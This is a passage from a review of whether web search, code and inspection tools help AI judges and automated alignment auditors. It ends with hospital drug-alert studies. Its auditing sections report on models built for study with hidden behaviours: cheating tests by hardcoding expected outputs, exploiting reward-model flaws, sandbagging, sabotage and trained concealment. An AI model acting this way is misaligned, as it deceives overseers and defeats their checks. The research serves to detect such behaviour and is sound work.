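Someone has to prepare a reference answer or a rubric in advance, but a judge that can search the web or run code can gather its own evidence. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps that these tools can fill. The text a judge reads may not show what happened outside it, such as whether a program runs or an agent saved a file. It may also make claims about facts that the judge never learned.

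Web search and code tools have made some judges much more accurate and others less accurate. Studies of judges show where accuracy rises and where it falls, but much of the evidence on why comes from models that were solving problems rather than judging answers.

### A judge that chooses its tools

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a system that decides which of two responses is better. A language model first answers questions about each response, such as whether running code would help to check it. The system then runs the tools that fit. One tool splits a response into separate claims and searches the web for each, another runs code and can write tests for it, and a third uses code to check mathematics. A language model then reads the results along with the two responses and picks the better response.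 If no tool fits, the system uses the verdict of an ordinary judge without tools.

The table compares the system with two ordinary judges, both built on GPT-4o. The simple judge just picks the better response. The other, ArenaHard, has longer instructions and writes its own answer before judging.

| Pairs of responses | Ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coding problems | ArenaHard | 38% | 72% |
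| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Simple | 75% | 93% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | ArenaHard | 88% | 93% |

The 34-point gain on hard coding problems is large partly because the ordinary judge scored only 38%, which is worse than chance. Each of the 310 pairs contained an existing correct solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. The ordinary judges, which were also GPT models, tended to prefer the failed attempt, perhaps because models favour writing like their own. Choosing at random would have gained 12 of the 34 points. Running the code gained far more than that, so the tool clearly helped.

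On the factual answers, ArenaHard, which gives the same model better instructions, was right 15 percentage points more often than the simple judge. Adding the tools raised accuracy by only two more points, or about two of the 100 pairs.

The results on mathematics were mixed. Findeis and colleagues also collected 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had got wrong and paired each official answer with GPT-4o's. The tool-using system was right on only about 56% of these pairs. It beat some of the ordinary judges, but ArenaHard did better without tools. On RewardMATH, another set of 483 problems, the tools helped both judges.

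### Little to gain and much to lose

On easy coding problems, the tools made good judges worse. Without the tools, judges built on GPT-4-class models were right on more than 97% of these pairs, and accuracy fell by up to 9 points when the system ran code. The set has 164 pairs for each programming language, so the tools had at most five mistakes per language to correct, while a 9-point loss means about 15 more pairs judged incorrectly.

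This is a *ceiling effect*, in which a judge near the maximum score has almost no room to improve but plenty of room to get worse. In the formula for a second opinion, if the judge is already right 97% of the time, the gain can't exceed three points, while overturning even a small share of the right answers can lower accuracy by more than that. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running code added noise, though they did not test this. A high baseline doesn't guarantee a loss, however. The ordinary judges also did well on short factual answers and simple mathematics, yet the tools helped slightly on the factual answers. On the mathematics, they helped the simpler judges a good deal and made almost no difference to ArenaHard.

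The system's design makes the ceiling effect stronger. When a tool fits, the system ignores the ordinary judge's verdict and makes a fresh decision. It fell back on the ordinary judge for only 0.2% of the hard coding pairs, so its score there hardly depended on which judge it was meant to help. The reported gain, from 38% to 72%, therefore mostly reflects how weak that judge was. A judge that was already right 97% of the time would have become much less accurate.

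Findeis and colleagues also tested the system on general chat and safety tasks, for which they had not designed the tools. The system found no suitable tool for 74% of these pairs, and accuracy fell by no more than about two points. They then read 30 cases in which the system had used a tool and reached the wrong verdict. In nine, it had chosen the wrong tool. For example, it sometimes checked the facts in two responses to a dangerous request and picked the more accurate one, when it should have picked the one that refused.

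In 18 of the 30 cases, the ordinary judge was wrong too, so the tools failed to help but didn't cause the error. In six of those 18, the system also used an unsuitable tool. Because the researchers read only errors, the review doesn't show how often the system chooses an unsuitable tool overall. It also didn't cover the easy coding pairs, so the reason for the largest loss remains uncertain.

### What newer judges achieve

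The models in that study are more than two years old. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on recordings of people doing long tasks on a computer, with a median of 121 steps. The judge had to decide whether the recorded work fulfilled an instruction. In the faulty cases, the researchers had replaced the instruction with one for a closely related task, so the work looked complete but was wrong in some detail. For example, one recording shows someone designing a logo with a pentagon when the instruction asks for a triangle.

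Some judges received the whole recording at once, as screenshots and a list of actions. Others worked as coding agents that could search the recording and open screenshots as needed. The table shows results for four models on the 528 hardest cases.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, without → with tools | Sound work accepted | Faulty work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% → 80.9% | 56% → 72% | 81% → 90% |
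| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% → 77.7% | 70% → 66% | 85% → 90% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% → 70.4% | 94% → 75% | 62% → 65% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% → 46.8% | 63% → 62% | 57% → 32% |

With web search and code, GPT-5.5 got better at recognising both sound and faulty work. Qwen caught slightly more faults but rejected far more sound work, while Gemma missed many more faults. Gemma's score below 50% may be partly due to missing or unreadable verdicts, which count as errors.

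The comparison changes more than the tools, because the software around the model also controls how it sees screenshots and how much of the record it keeps in view. When Lù and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Qwen in a different coding agent, their scores changed by 3.7 and 1.2 points, much less than the differences in the table. The choice of coding agent is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but this test doesn't separate the effect of opening files from the other changes.

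The easier cases show some sign of the ceiling effect. GPT-5.5 rose from 84% to 93% with tools, while the two judges that did best without tools, at 96% and 94%, each lost two to three points.

Tools seem most useful when the evidence lies outside the response being judged. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), judges had to check work that involved web searches, files and databases, and office documents. Giving a model tools raised its score by about 13 points on average. You et al. found less consistent gains on tests where the judge picks the best of two or more responses. In many of those tests, the responses contain most of what the judge needs, so a tool can add less.

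### Judges trained to use code

Training also makes a large difference. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, first gave a code tool to Qwen3-8B, a small model not specially trained to use one. On reasoning, coding and instruction-following tasks, its accuracy barely changed when it compared two responses side by side (65.5% to 65.7%), but fell from 61.1% to 56.7% when it scored each response separately.

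The largest of these losses was on instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words, where code should help most. Accuracy with separate scoring fell from 57% to 34%. Only about 5% of the untrained model's code had syntax errors, so broken code probably explains little of that loss. Simple checks may also have often given both responses the same score, which would leave the judge unable to tell which was better.

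Xu and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning. It received no reward for a wrong verdict. For a correct verdict, it received the full reward if its answer followed the required format and any code ran without errors in at most three calls, and a tenth of that reward otherwise. On chat and safety questions, it also had to avoid using the tool to receive the full reward. The training therefore covered when and how to use code, as well as which verdict to reach. Accuracy on the side-by-side comparisons rose to 75.7%.

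In one example, a user had asked for a letter entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. The original model, working without code, counted 23 Os in the first response and 20 in the second, and chose the second. The trained judge wrote a short program that counted 58 and 60, and found that the second response was not all in capitals.

To separate the tool's effect from the training's, the researchers also trained a judge without code on the same data. The judge with code did better on reasoning and following instructions, and the one without it did slightly better on chat and safety. *OpenReward* (2025) similarly trains a judge to choose tools one after another when it checks long answers that depend on outside knowledge.

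Even a strong model without this training can lose accuracy on tasks it already does well. Xu and colleagues found that using code raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 74.8% to 78.0% on the tasks where Qwen3-8B had gained nothing. On RewardBench, a broader and easier collection that includes chat and safety, using code lowered its accuracy from 93.4% to 90.1%.

### When a check replaces the reasoning

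A tool can change how a model works even if all of the tool's outputs are correct. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied this in models that solve competition mathematics, not in judges. They collected 1,679 problems that a language model had rated as ones where code is useful but not enough for a full solution. Seven models tried 1,000 of these with and without a tool for running code.

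When models could run code, they sometimes tested many cases and treated the result as a proof. For example, n^17 + 9 and (n + 1)^17 + 9 can share a factor larger than 1, but the smallest n for which they do has 52 digits. A model that tested the first billion values of n would find no shared factor and could wrongly conclude that there never is one.

In competition problems, a pattern that holds for many cases often holds for all of them, so a model can get the right answer by testing cases without showing why it is right. In one of the study's examples, a model without the tool derived a minimum value step by step. With the tool, it searched for the minimum numerically and reached the same answer. The researchers call this "tool-induced myopia". They do not object to using code just for calculation, as long as the model also gives the necessary argument.

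| Average of seven models | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Steps of the reference solution that were missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| How often a grader preferred the reasoning | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Score for the correctness of individual steps | 76.7% | 71.1% |

The last three rows cover only solutions with the right final answer. On average, code helped models find the answer but made their reasoning slightly worse. They made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more logical errors and unjustified assumptions.

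There were exceptions. With code, the grader preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions 59% of the time and slightly preferred o4-mini's. These two models' shares of right answers also rose the most, by 12 and 19 points. GPT-4.1-mini got slightly fewer answers right with code (28.7%, down from 30.0%). All seven models left out more of the reference steps when they had code, though for Gemini 2.5 Flash the difference was under one point.

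Differences this small should be read with caution, partly because the graders were language models. GPT-5, one of the seven models tested, compared the solutions and counted the missing steps, and a smaller model scored the individual steps. A valid solution that takes a different route from the reference also counts as having missing steps. The models also solved more problems with code than without it, and if the extra problems were harder, their solutions may have had more steps to miss.

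Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also manually reviewed the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found the problem in 54% of them. This confirms that the problem occurs, but is weak evidence of how common it is, because they chose solutions that had already scored poorly on their measures. Reasoning was also worse when models called the tool more often, but models may call it more often on harder problems.

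The study didn't test judges, but the same habit would matter for a judge that has to decide whether a proof is valid. Such a judge could test the theorem on thousands of cases, find that it holds each time, and pass a proof with a gap in it. The same test may be enough if the judge only has to decide whether a final answer is right.

### Choosing a tool, handling it and believing it

A model with tools can lose accuracy when it chooses a tool, handles the tool's format, or relies on its output. These losses call for different remedies, and most of the evidence that distinguishes them comes from models solving problems rather than judging answers.

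A model that chooses the wrong tool can use up all its turns on it. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent built on Qwen3-8B that had to find a line of dialogue in an online video. It called a nonexistent video analysis tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. When the same agent planned first, it noticed that it had no video tool and found the line with a single web search. Across all the tasks, planning reduced the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1. For judges, the closest evidence is the nine wrong choices in the review by Findeis and colleagues.

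The format for using tools can lower a model's accuracy even when the choice of tool is obvious. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on school-level word problems with a calculator as the only tool. It added one part of the process at a time to find where accuracy was lost.

| Right answers to word problems | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
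| Ordinary reasoning, no tool | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Prompt in the tool-calling format, still no tool | 85% | 79% | 87% |
| Calls to a dummy tool that does nothing useful | 31% | 51% | 49% |
| Calls to a working calculator | 52% | 76% | 77% |
| Calls to a tool that returns the right answer | 89% | 93% | 82% |

All three models scored 14 to 33 points lower with a working calculator than with no tool. Zhang and colleagues call the loss caused by the calling procedure the "tool-use tax". The models scored 21 to 28 points higher with the calculator than with the dummy tool, but 90–95% of the additional problems they solved were ones they could also solve with no tool. A common failure in the two Qwen models was stopping before doing all the necessary calculations.

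The dummy tool probably makes the tax look larger than it is. When a model calls the tool for a sum and gets nothing useful back, the reply itself may cause errors, apart from any caused by making the call. The comparison between the first and fourth rows avoids this problem, as does the last row, where GPT-4.1-mini was right less often with a tool that returned the answer than with no tool.

Distractions can't be the main cause of the tax. Zhang and colleagues added distracting material to many of the problems and present the tax as a weakness under such conditions, but the gap was even larger on the original problems, at 16 to 40 points. The type of task matters more. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, the models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points with tools. The word problems also leave little room for improvement, since two of the three models solved 91% of them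 without help.

Tools can cause similar problems for judges. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and code without the steps that had guided their own system, its accuracy did not noticeably improve on any of four sets of pairs. With the ArenaHard instructions, it often stopped giving its verdict in the required format, so the program could not read it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme failure in a problem-solving agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, which repeatedly got the format of its tool calls wrong and used a huge amount of computation as a result.

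The same study found that runs that used more computation tended to be less correct. This doesn't show that extra tool calls cause errors, because difficult problems would lead to both more computation and more errors. Su and colleagues also count it as inefficient when a model works out an answer and then uses a tool only to confirm it. That may be wasteful for a solver, but a judge is supposed to confirm answers.

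Models can be misled by believing a tool's output. This problem is most familiar from agents that adopt altered search results, but ordinary searches can cause it too. In one case described by Żywot and colleagues, the model knew the correct identification number for something, but a search returned the wrong one and the model used it in a calculation. In another, the model had given the right answer without tools, but when a search found nothing, it reported that it had insufficient information. An empty search result is weak evidence of whether the remembered answer was right.

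The overall results depended on whether the agent needed outside information. With direct access to tools, Qwen3-8B gained 10 points on GAIA, a set of tasks that often require searching or reading files, and 6.5 points on questions that combine several facts. It lost 5 points, or only about ten questions, on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching. But direct access also lowered GPQA scores for the larger Qwen3-32B, and for both models when they reasoned first.

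Żywot and colleagues blame search results that displaced correct knowledge, but the tool-use tax could produce the same pattern. The 8-billion-parameter model scored much higher on these questions (58.6%) when it planned first and passed its searches and calculations to separate helper agents. In that setup, it made only five tool calls across all 198 questions.

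## Why inspection tools often fail to help automated auditors

Unlike a judge checking an answer, someone auditing an AI model may not know what kind of fault to look for, or whether there is one. *Alignment auditing* means investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, such as a habit of flattering users or a bias towards one government. AI developers do this before releasing models and now give some of the work to AI agents. To test an auditing method, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it.

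*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on models with planted behaviours, giving it either chat alone or chat plus one of twelve tools. Some tools helped a great deal, but with others the agent did worse than with chat alone.

### How AuditBench works

The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies. One behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and another is to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the results the tests expect. Of the four copies with each behaviour, two learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. The researchers then trained every copy not to admit its behaviour. Half the copies saw only examples of evasive replies, while the other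 half were also penalised for replies that revealed the behaviour, which made them harder to audit.

The auditing agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), not counting what its tools returned, and then had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model in each of 13 set-ups, which makes more than 11,000 audits. The agent could always chat with the model and give it instructions. Twelve of the set-ups added one of these tools:

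| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Prefilling | Lets the agent write the first words of the model's reply |
| User sampling | Makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own |
| Text completion | Makes the model continue a piece of plain text, outside any conversation |
| Automatic versions of these three | A second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent receives all the results |
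| Transcript summaries | Describe 50 conversations in which Petri, another auditing program, had already probed the model |
| Steering (two kinds) | Alters the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty or towards confessing, and shows the result beside the normal reply |
| Sparse autoencoder | Breaks the internal activity into labelled features, such as a topic |
| Logit lens | Shows which words the model is leaning towards partway through its computation |
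| Activation oracle | A second language model that describes the internal activity in words |

The best tools were the automatic ones, which need no access to the model's internal activity.

| Set-up | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Automatic text completion | 58.0% |
| Automatic user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automatic prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the automation | 34.5–35.0% |
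| Transcript summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

These figures come from a corrected version of the study. In an earlier summary, Sheshadri and colleagues put chat alone at about 37%, but they then found an error in some of the training data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.

How much a tool helped depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The easiest models to audit had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. On these, the five tools that read or alter internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, auditors using the same tools scored between 3 and 4 points lower than with chat alone.

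The hardest group of models had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On these models, nine of the twelve tools scored below chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. With 224 audits per set-up, 2.1 points is about five audits, which could easily be chance. The nine lower scores are also weaker evidence of harm than they seem, because every tool was compared with the same chat-alone score. If that score was slightly high by chance, most tools would look harmful. The result shows fairly clearly that no tool helped much on these models, but it doesn't show which tools, if any, made the agent worse.

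### Good evidence, unsuccessful agents

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model read a tool's output and immediately made ten guesses. In another, a judge who knew the planted behaviour looked for strong evidence of it in each piece of output. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, a problem the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

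The second test partly explains why. A tool passed it on a given model if at least a tenth of its outputs were strong evidence, even if the rest were useless or misleading. The agent, unlike the judge, was not told what to look for, so a tool that passed could still give it mostly false leads.

Sometimes the agent hardly used its tool. Agents with ordinary text completion never called it in two thirds of their audits. Where the automatic version reliably exposed a document-trained model's behaviour, agents with the ordinary version found it only about 15% of the time. Agents with prefilling often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed little. The automatic tools solve this problem by writing the prompts themselves. They also do a lot of extra work that doesn't count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens, so some of their 16- to 23-point gains may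 come from the number of prompts.

If an agent doesn't use a tool, that can explain why the tool doesn't help, but not why it makes the agent do worse. An agent that ignores a tool should do about as well as it would with chat alone, and agents given any of the three ordinary prompting tools did score almost the same as agents with only chat.

In other audits, the agents saw useful evidence but never reached the right hypothesis. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether the model was writing the expected answers directly into its programs. Another model became much more excitable as a conversation went on. The transcript summaries described its growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook this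 for flattery.

The same kind of evidence can be enough when it leaves the agent less to work out. One of the models was biased against AI regulation. Agents discovered this once in 16 audits with chat alone, eight times with the sparse autoencoder, which listed features about AI governance, and 14 times with the activation oracle. Once an agent knew the topic, it could ask the model about AI policy. An agent that knows only that a model's behaviour involves programming has many more possibilities to test.

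### How a tool can displace the agent's own search

A tool can also do harm by taking the place of exploration that would have worked. This *displaced exploration* can happen even when the agent believes nothing false, because the agent spends its effort on what the tool shows it and looks less at everything else.

One planted behaviour was a strong concern for animal welfare, which led the model to withhold information from users who might harm animals. Agents found it in 60 of 64 audits with chat alone, but in only 37 when they also had the transcript summaries. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for sabotage, so they were unlikely to reveal much about the model's concern for animals.

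Agents that read the summaries probed the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these audits, the agents also used their probes to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Agents with chat alone almost never raised that idea.

Fewer probes could account for most of the loss, by a rough calculation. Agents with chat alone missed the behaviour in 4 of 64 audits, or 6.25%. If every probe has the same independent chance of revealing it, an agent that makes a third as many probes should miss it in about 40% of audits (the cube root of 0.0625), and so find it in about 39 of 64. The actual figure was 37. The match may be partly luck, since the drop to a third is an average over all the behaviours and some probes are more likely to reveal a behaviour than others.

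The summaries did help with other behaviours. They raised the number of successful audits from 17 to 41 out of 64 for a model that deferred to users even when the users were wrong. This gain almost exactly offsets the loss on animal welfare, so the lower overall score must come from the other twelve behaviours. The overall score therefore depends on which behaviours the researchers planted, and a different selection might have made the summaries look useful.

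Honesty steering distracted the agents in a different way. Steered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour. The agents noticed that these replies differed from normal ones and spent their time investigating the difference. Even on the easiest group of models, honesty steering lowered the success rate by 11 points and the summaries lowered it by 5.

The agents couldn't avoid honesty steering, because the steering tool replaced the ordinary chat function and returned both a normal and a steered reply to every question. But the other kind of steering worked the same way and was among the more helpful of the five tools that use internal activity. The false confessions therefore probably mattered more than having to read two replies.

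Summaries also had mixed effects in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), where language models looked for mistakes in test questions for AI agents. On one set of biology tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the exact mistake less often when given summaries of how an agent had attempted the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified it more often but had fewer partial matches, and GPT-5.4's results changed little.

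### Earlier audits in which tools mattered

Two studies from 2025 had more encouraging results for inspection tools. In the first, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues had four human teams investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had learned to exploit mistakes in a *reward model*, a program that scores replies during training. Its training included invented documents about a research paper listing 52 such mistakes, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide the reason. Three teams discovered the hidden objective, with help from methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data.

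Anthropic later gave agents the same challenge, in work by Bricken and colleagues. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and a further process combined their findings. Tools for inspecting the model's internal activity and for searching its training data by meaning were key to these successes. Individual agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, as agents in AuditBench later did with ideas from the summaries. The success rates may overstate how well the agents would do on a new model, because Anthropic had used this one while developing them.

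The tools may have mattered more in this challenge because the auditors could learn much less from chat. A conversation can reveal that a model puts chocolate in too many recipes, but not that dozens of such habits have a common cause. In AuditBench, the right question can usually expose the hidden behaviour, so using a tool is more likely to take time away from something useful.

The sparse autoencoders also had an advantage that auditors may not always have. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an indirect way of finding those documents.

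Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the challenge with a stronger auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a new tool, the *natural language autoencoder*. It uses one language model to describe a model's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct that activity from the description. Researchers train the two together, which rewards descriptions that preserve a lot of information. Agents with this tool could find the root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any set-up.

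Even with this stronger auditor, giving the agent more material to search could make it less successful. Agents that could search only the *pretraining* data, the text a model learns from first, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The invented documents were in the pretraining data, but agents with access to everything assumed the problem came from later training and mostly looked there. Agents restricted to the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The new tool did not help these agents, and the researchers describe it as almost a distraction from a search that was already working.

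### Stronger investigators

Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, so AuditBench's results may partly reflect a weak investigator using complicated tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. The tools' design could also be at fault. The three tools that describe internal activity always used the same 50 prompts, so an agent that suspected something could not use them to examine a particular reply. The researchers had also tuned the tools only on models with the milder training against confessing, which might help explain why the tools did worse on the other models.

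*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger investigators on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, the open model Gemma-3-27B often misstated the range of numbers that a short program would return. Renaming two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 replies to one. An investigator saw the original conversation and a proposed edit like this, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. It could make up to five calls to a tool that read Gemma's internal activity, choosing which parts of the conversation to inspect.

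The scores below show how often an investigator gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that changed the behaviour than to one that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Tool | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

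No tool helped any investigator, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. Opus did no better with ten tool calls than with two. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't improve results. A weak investigator or a tight limit on tool calls therefore can't explain these results. A failure to think of the right hypothesis can't explain them either, because the investigators received it with the question.

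The more likely problem is that the tools' output lacked the information the investigators needed. The natural language autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but almost never included an explicit statement that one caused the other. A language-model judge found such a statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Less explicit clues were common but mostly repeated what the investigator could already see in the conversation.

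Some outputs were misleading. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma used "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to giving examples of famous streamers, who include xQc. With these descriptions, the investigator wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, although it had leaned slightly towards the right answer without the autoencoder.

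Overall, the autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. Balanced accuracy therefore fell only slightly, from about 0.74 to 0.72. The change was mostly a shift in Opus's threshold for predicting an effect, with a small loss in its ability to tell the two kinds of edit apart.

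This task is narrower than an audit, and anyone with access to the model could get the answer by making the edit and running the model. The study also excluded steering, because changing the model's internal activity would come too close to running the experiment. The study is strong evidence about using reading tools to explain particular replies, but it doesn't show how a strong agent would do on AuditBench.

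### Planted and natural behaviours

Tests with planted behaviours probably overstate how well inspection tools work on the ordinary models that developers want to audit. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves traces that don't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word that the user never mentioned. An auditor can find these by looking for anything out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. This may be why the natural language autoencoder helped with the planted objective but not with Gemma's natural behaviours.

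The training method used to plant a behaviour can also change which inspection tools seem to work. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that tool results depend strongly on this method, even when the behaviour is the same. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about patients' race, sex or age in medical models and had an agent audit 163 of the models. All three of their inspection tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but for the age bias, honesty steering lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. A tool's ranking on one set of planted behaviours therefore only weakly predicts how it will do on another. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats getting auditing agents to benefit clearly from these tools as an unsolved problem.

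AuditBench's success rates also don't show how often a tool would lead an auditor to accuse a sound model, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a human team trying to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests wrongly flagged all three harmless models in the first phase, partly because of contradictory evidence and distracting quirks. By contrast, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

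## Ways of adding aids that avoid the harm

Doctors who dismiss nearly every alert and agents that copy nearly every tool result need opposite corrections, so no single remedy suits all judges. Most remedies that researchers have tested protect judges from wrong aids but tend to reduce the benefit of right ones, so whether a remedy is worth using depends on how often the aid is wrong.

### Fewer and better warnings

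The obvious remedy for alert fatigue is to send fewer alerts. In 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off its ordering software's warnings about intermediate drug interactions but kept those about severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that triggered an alert of any kind fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that staff cancelled rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

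This doesn't show that staff paid more attention. On orders with a single alert, they accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction warnings before the change (2.1%) and 175 of 4,461 after it (3.9%). If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe warnings and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would produce these figures. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart in the earlier records. Staff didn't accept other alerts more often. They accepted 7.7% of duplicate-drug warnings in both periods, and their acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

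After the change, staff cancelled a few hundred fewer orders in total in response to alerts. Some of the cancellations that no longer happened might have protected patients, but the study did not measure harm.

A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units gives better evidence. The units switched in random order to software that warned only about drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. Researchers counted the combinations patients received, not the alerts doctors accepted. The 9,887 patients received 26.2 high-risk combinations per thousand drug administrations with the tailored warnings and 35.6 without them. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). According to the review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, patients also spent less time in intensive care, and doctors properly monitored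 more of the remaining high-risk combinations.

Four of the nine units had no interaction warnings before the trial, so some of the benefit may come from having warnings at all. The main result also covers only high-risk combinations, so it doesn't show what happened with the interactions the software no longer flagged.

The Dutch researchers tailored the warnings to their patients, while Bayview relied on a vendor's general severity ratings. Such ratings can produce many unhelpful alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a hospital where prescribers dismissed 88.2% of 38,409 alerts rated "very severe". One pairing of blood thinners accounted for about half of the alerts. Others were false because the software ignored facts about the patient, such as heart-rhythm measurements. Pharmacists who reviewed dismissed alerts saw reason to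 recommend something in only 3.2% of cases, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. People evidently respond to a second warning when someone has checked it first.

Narrower warnings miss some real dangers. The Bayview study cites research on drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, which found that limiting alerts to the most obvious drugs would have identified less than half of the patients at risk of a dangerous arrhythmia. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) questioned whether it is safe to suppress alerts for several common reasons. They suggested studying alternatives, such as clearer wording or alerts that don't interrupt as long as the patient's test results stay within limits. Switching off alerts for experts is also risky because they can still be distracted or forget something they know, as *Development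 of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* notes.

Hospitals can also keep all the alerts but make the serious ones stand out. Paterno and colleagues compared two academic hospitals. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, both used the same interaction database, but only one ranked its alerts by severity. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* reports that clinicians at the hospital with ranked alerts accepted all of the most severe ones, compared with 34% at the other hospital. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the 100% rate suggests that the software may have made these alerts very hard to dismiss.

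An alert that is hard to dismiss can itself cause harm, so it has to be right nearly every time. In a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to ordinary practice or to an alert that nearly blocked them from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the blocking alerts, compared with 13.5% under ordinary practice. But four patients in the blocking-alert group had to wait for a drug they needed. Penn Medicine reports that the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because of these delays, although none of the four patients came to harm.

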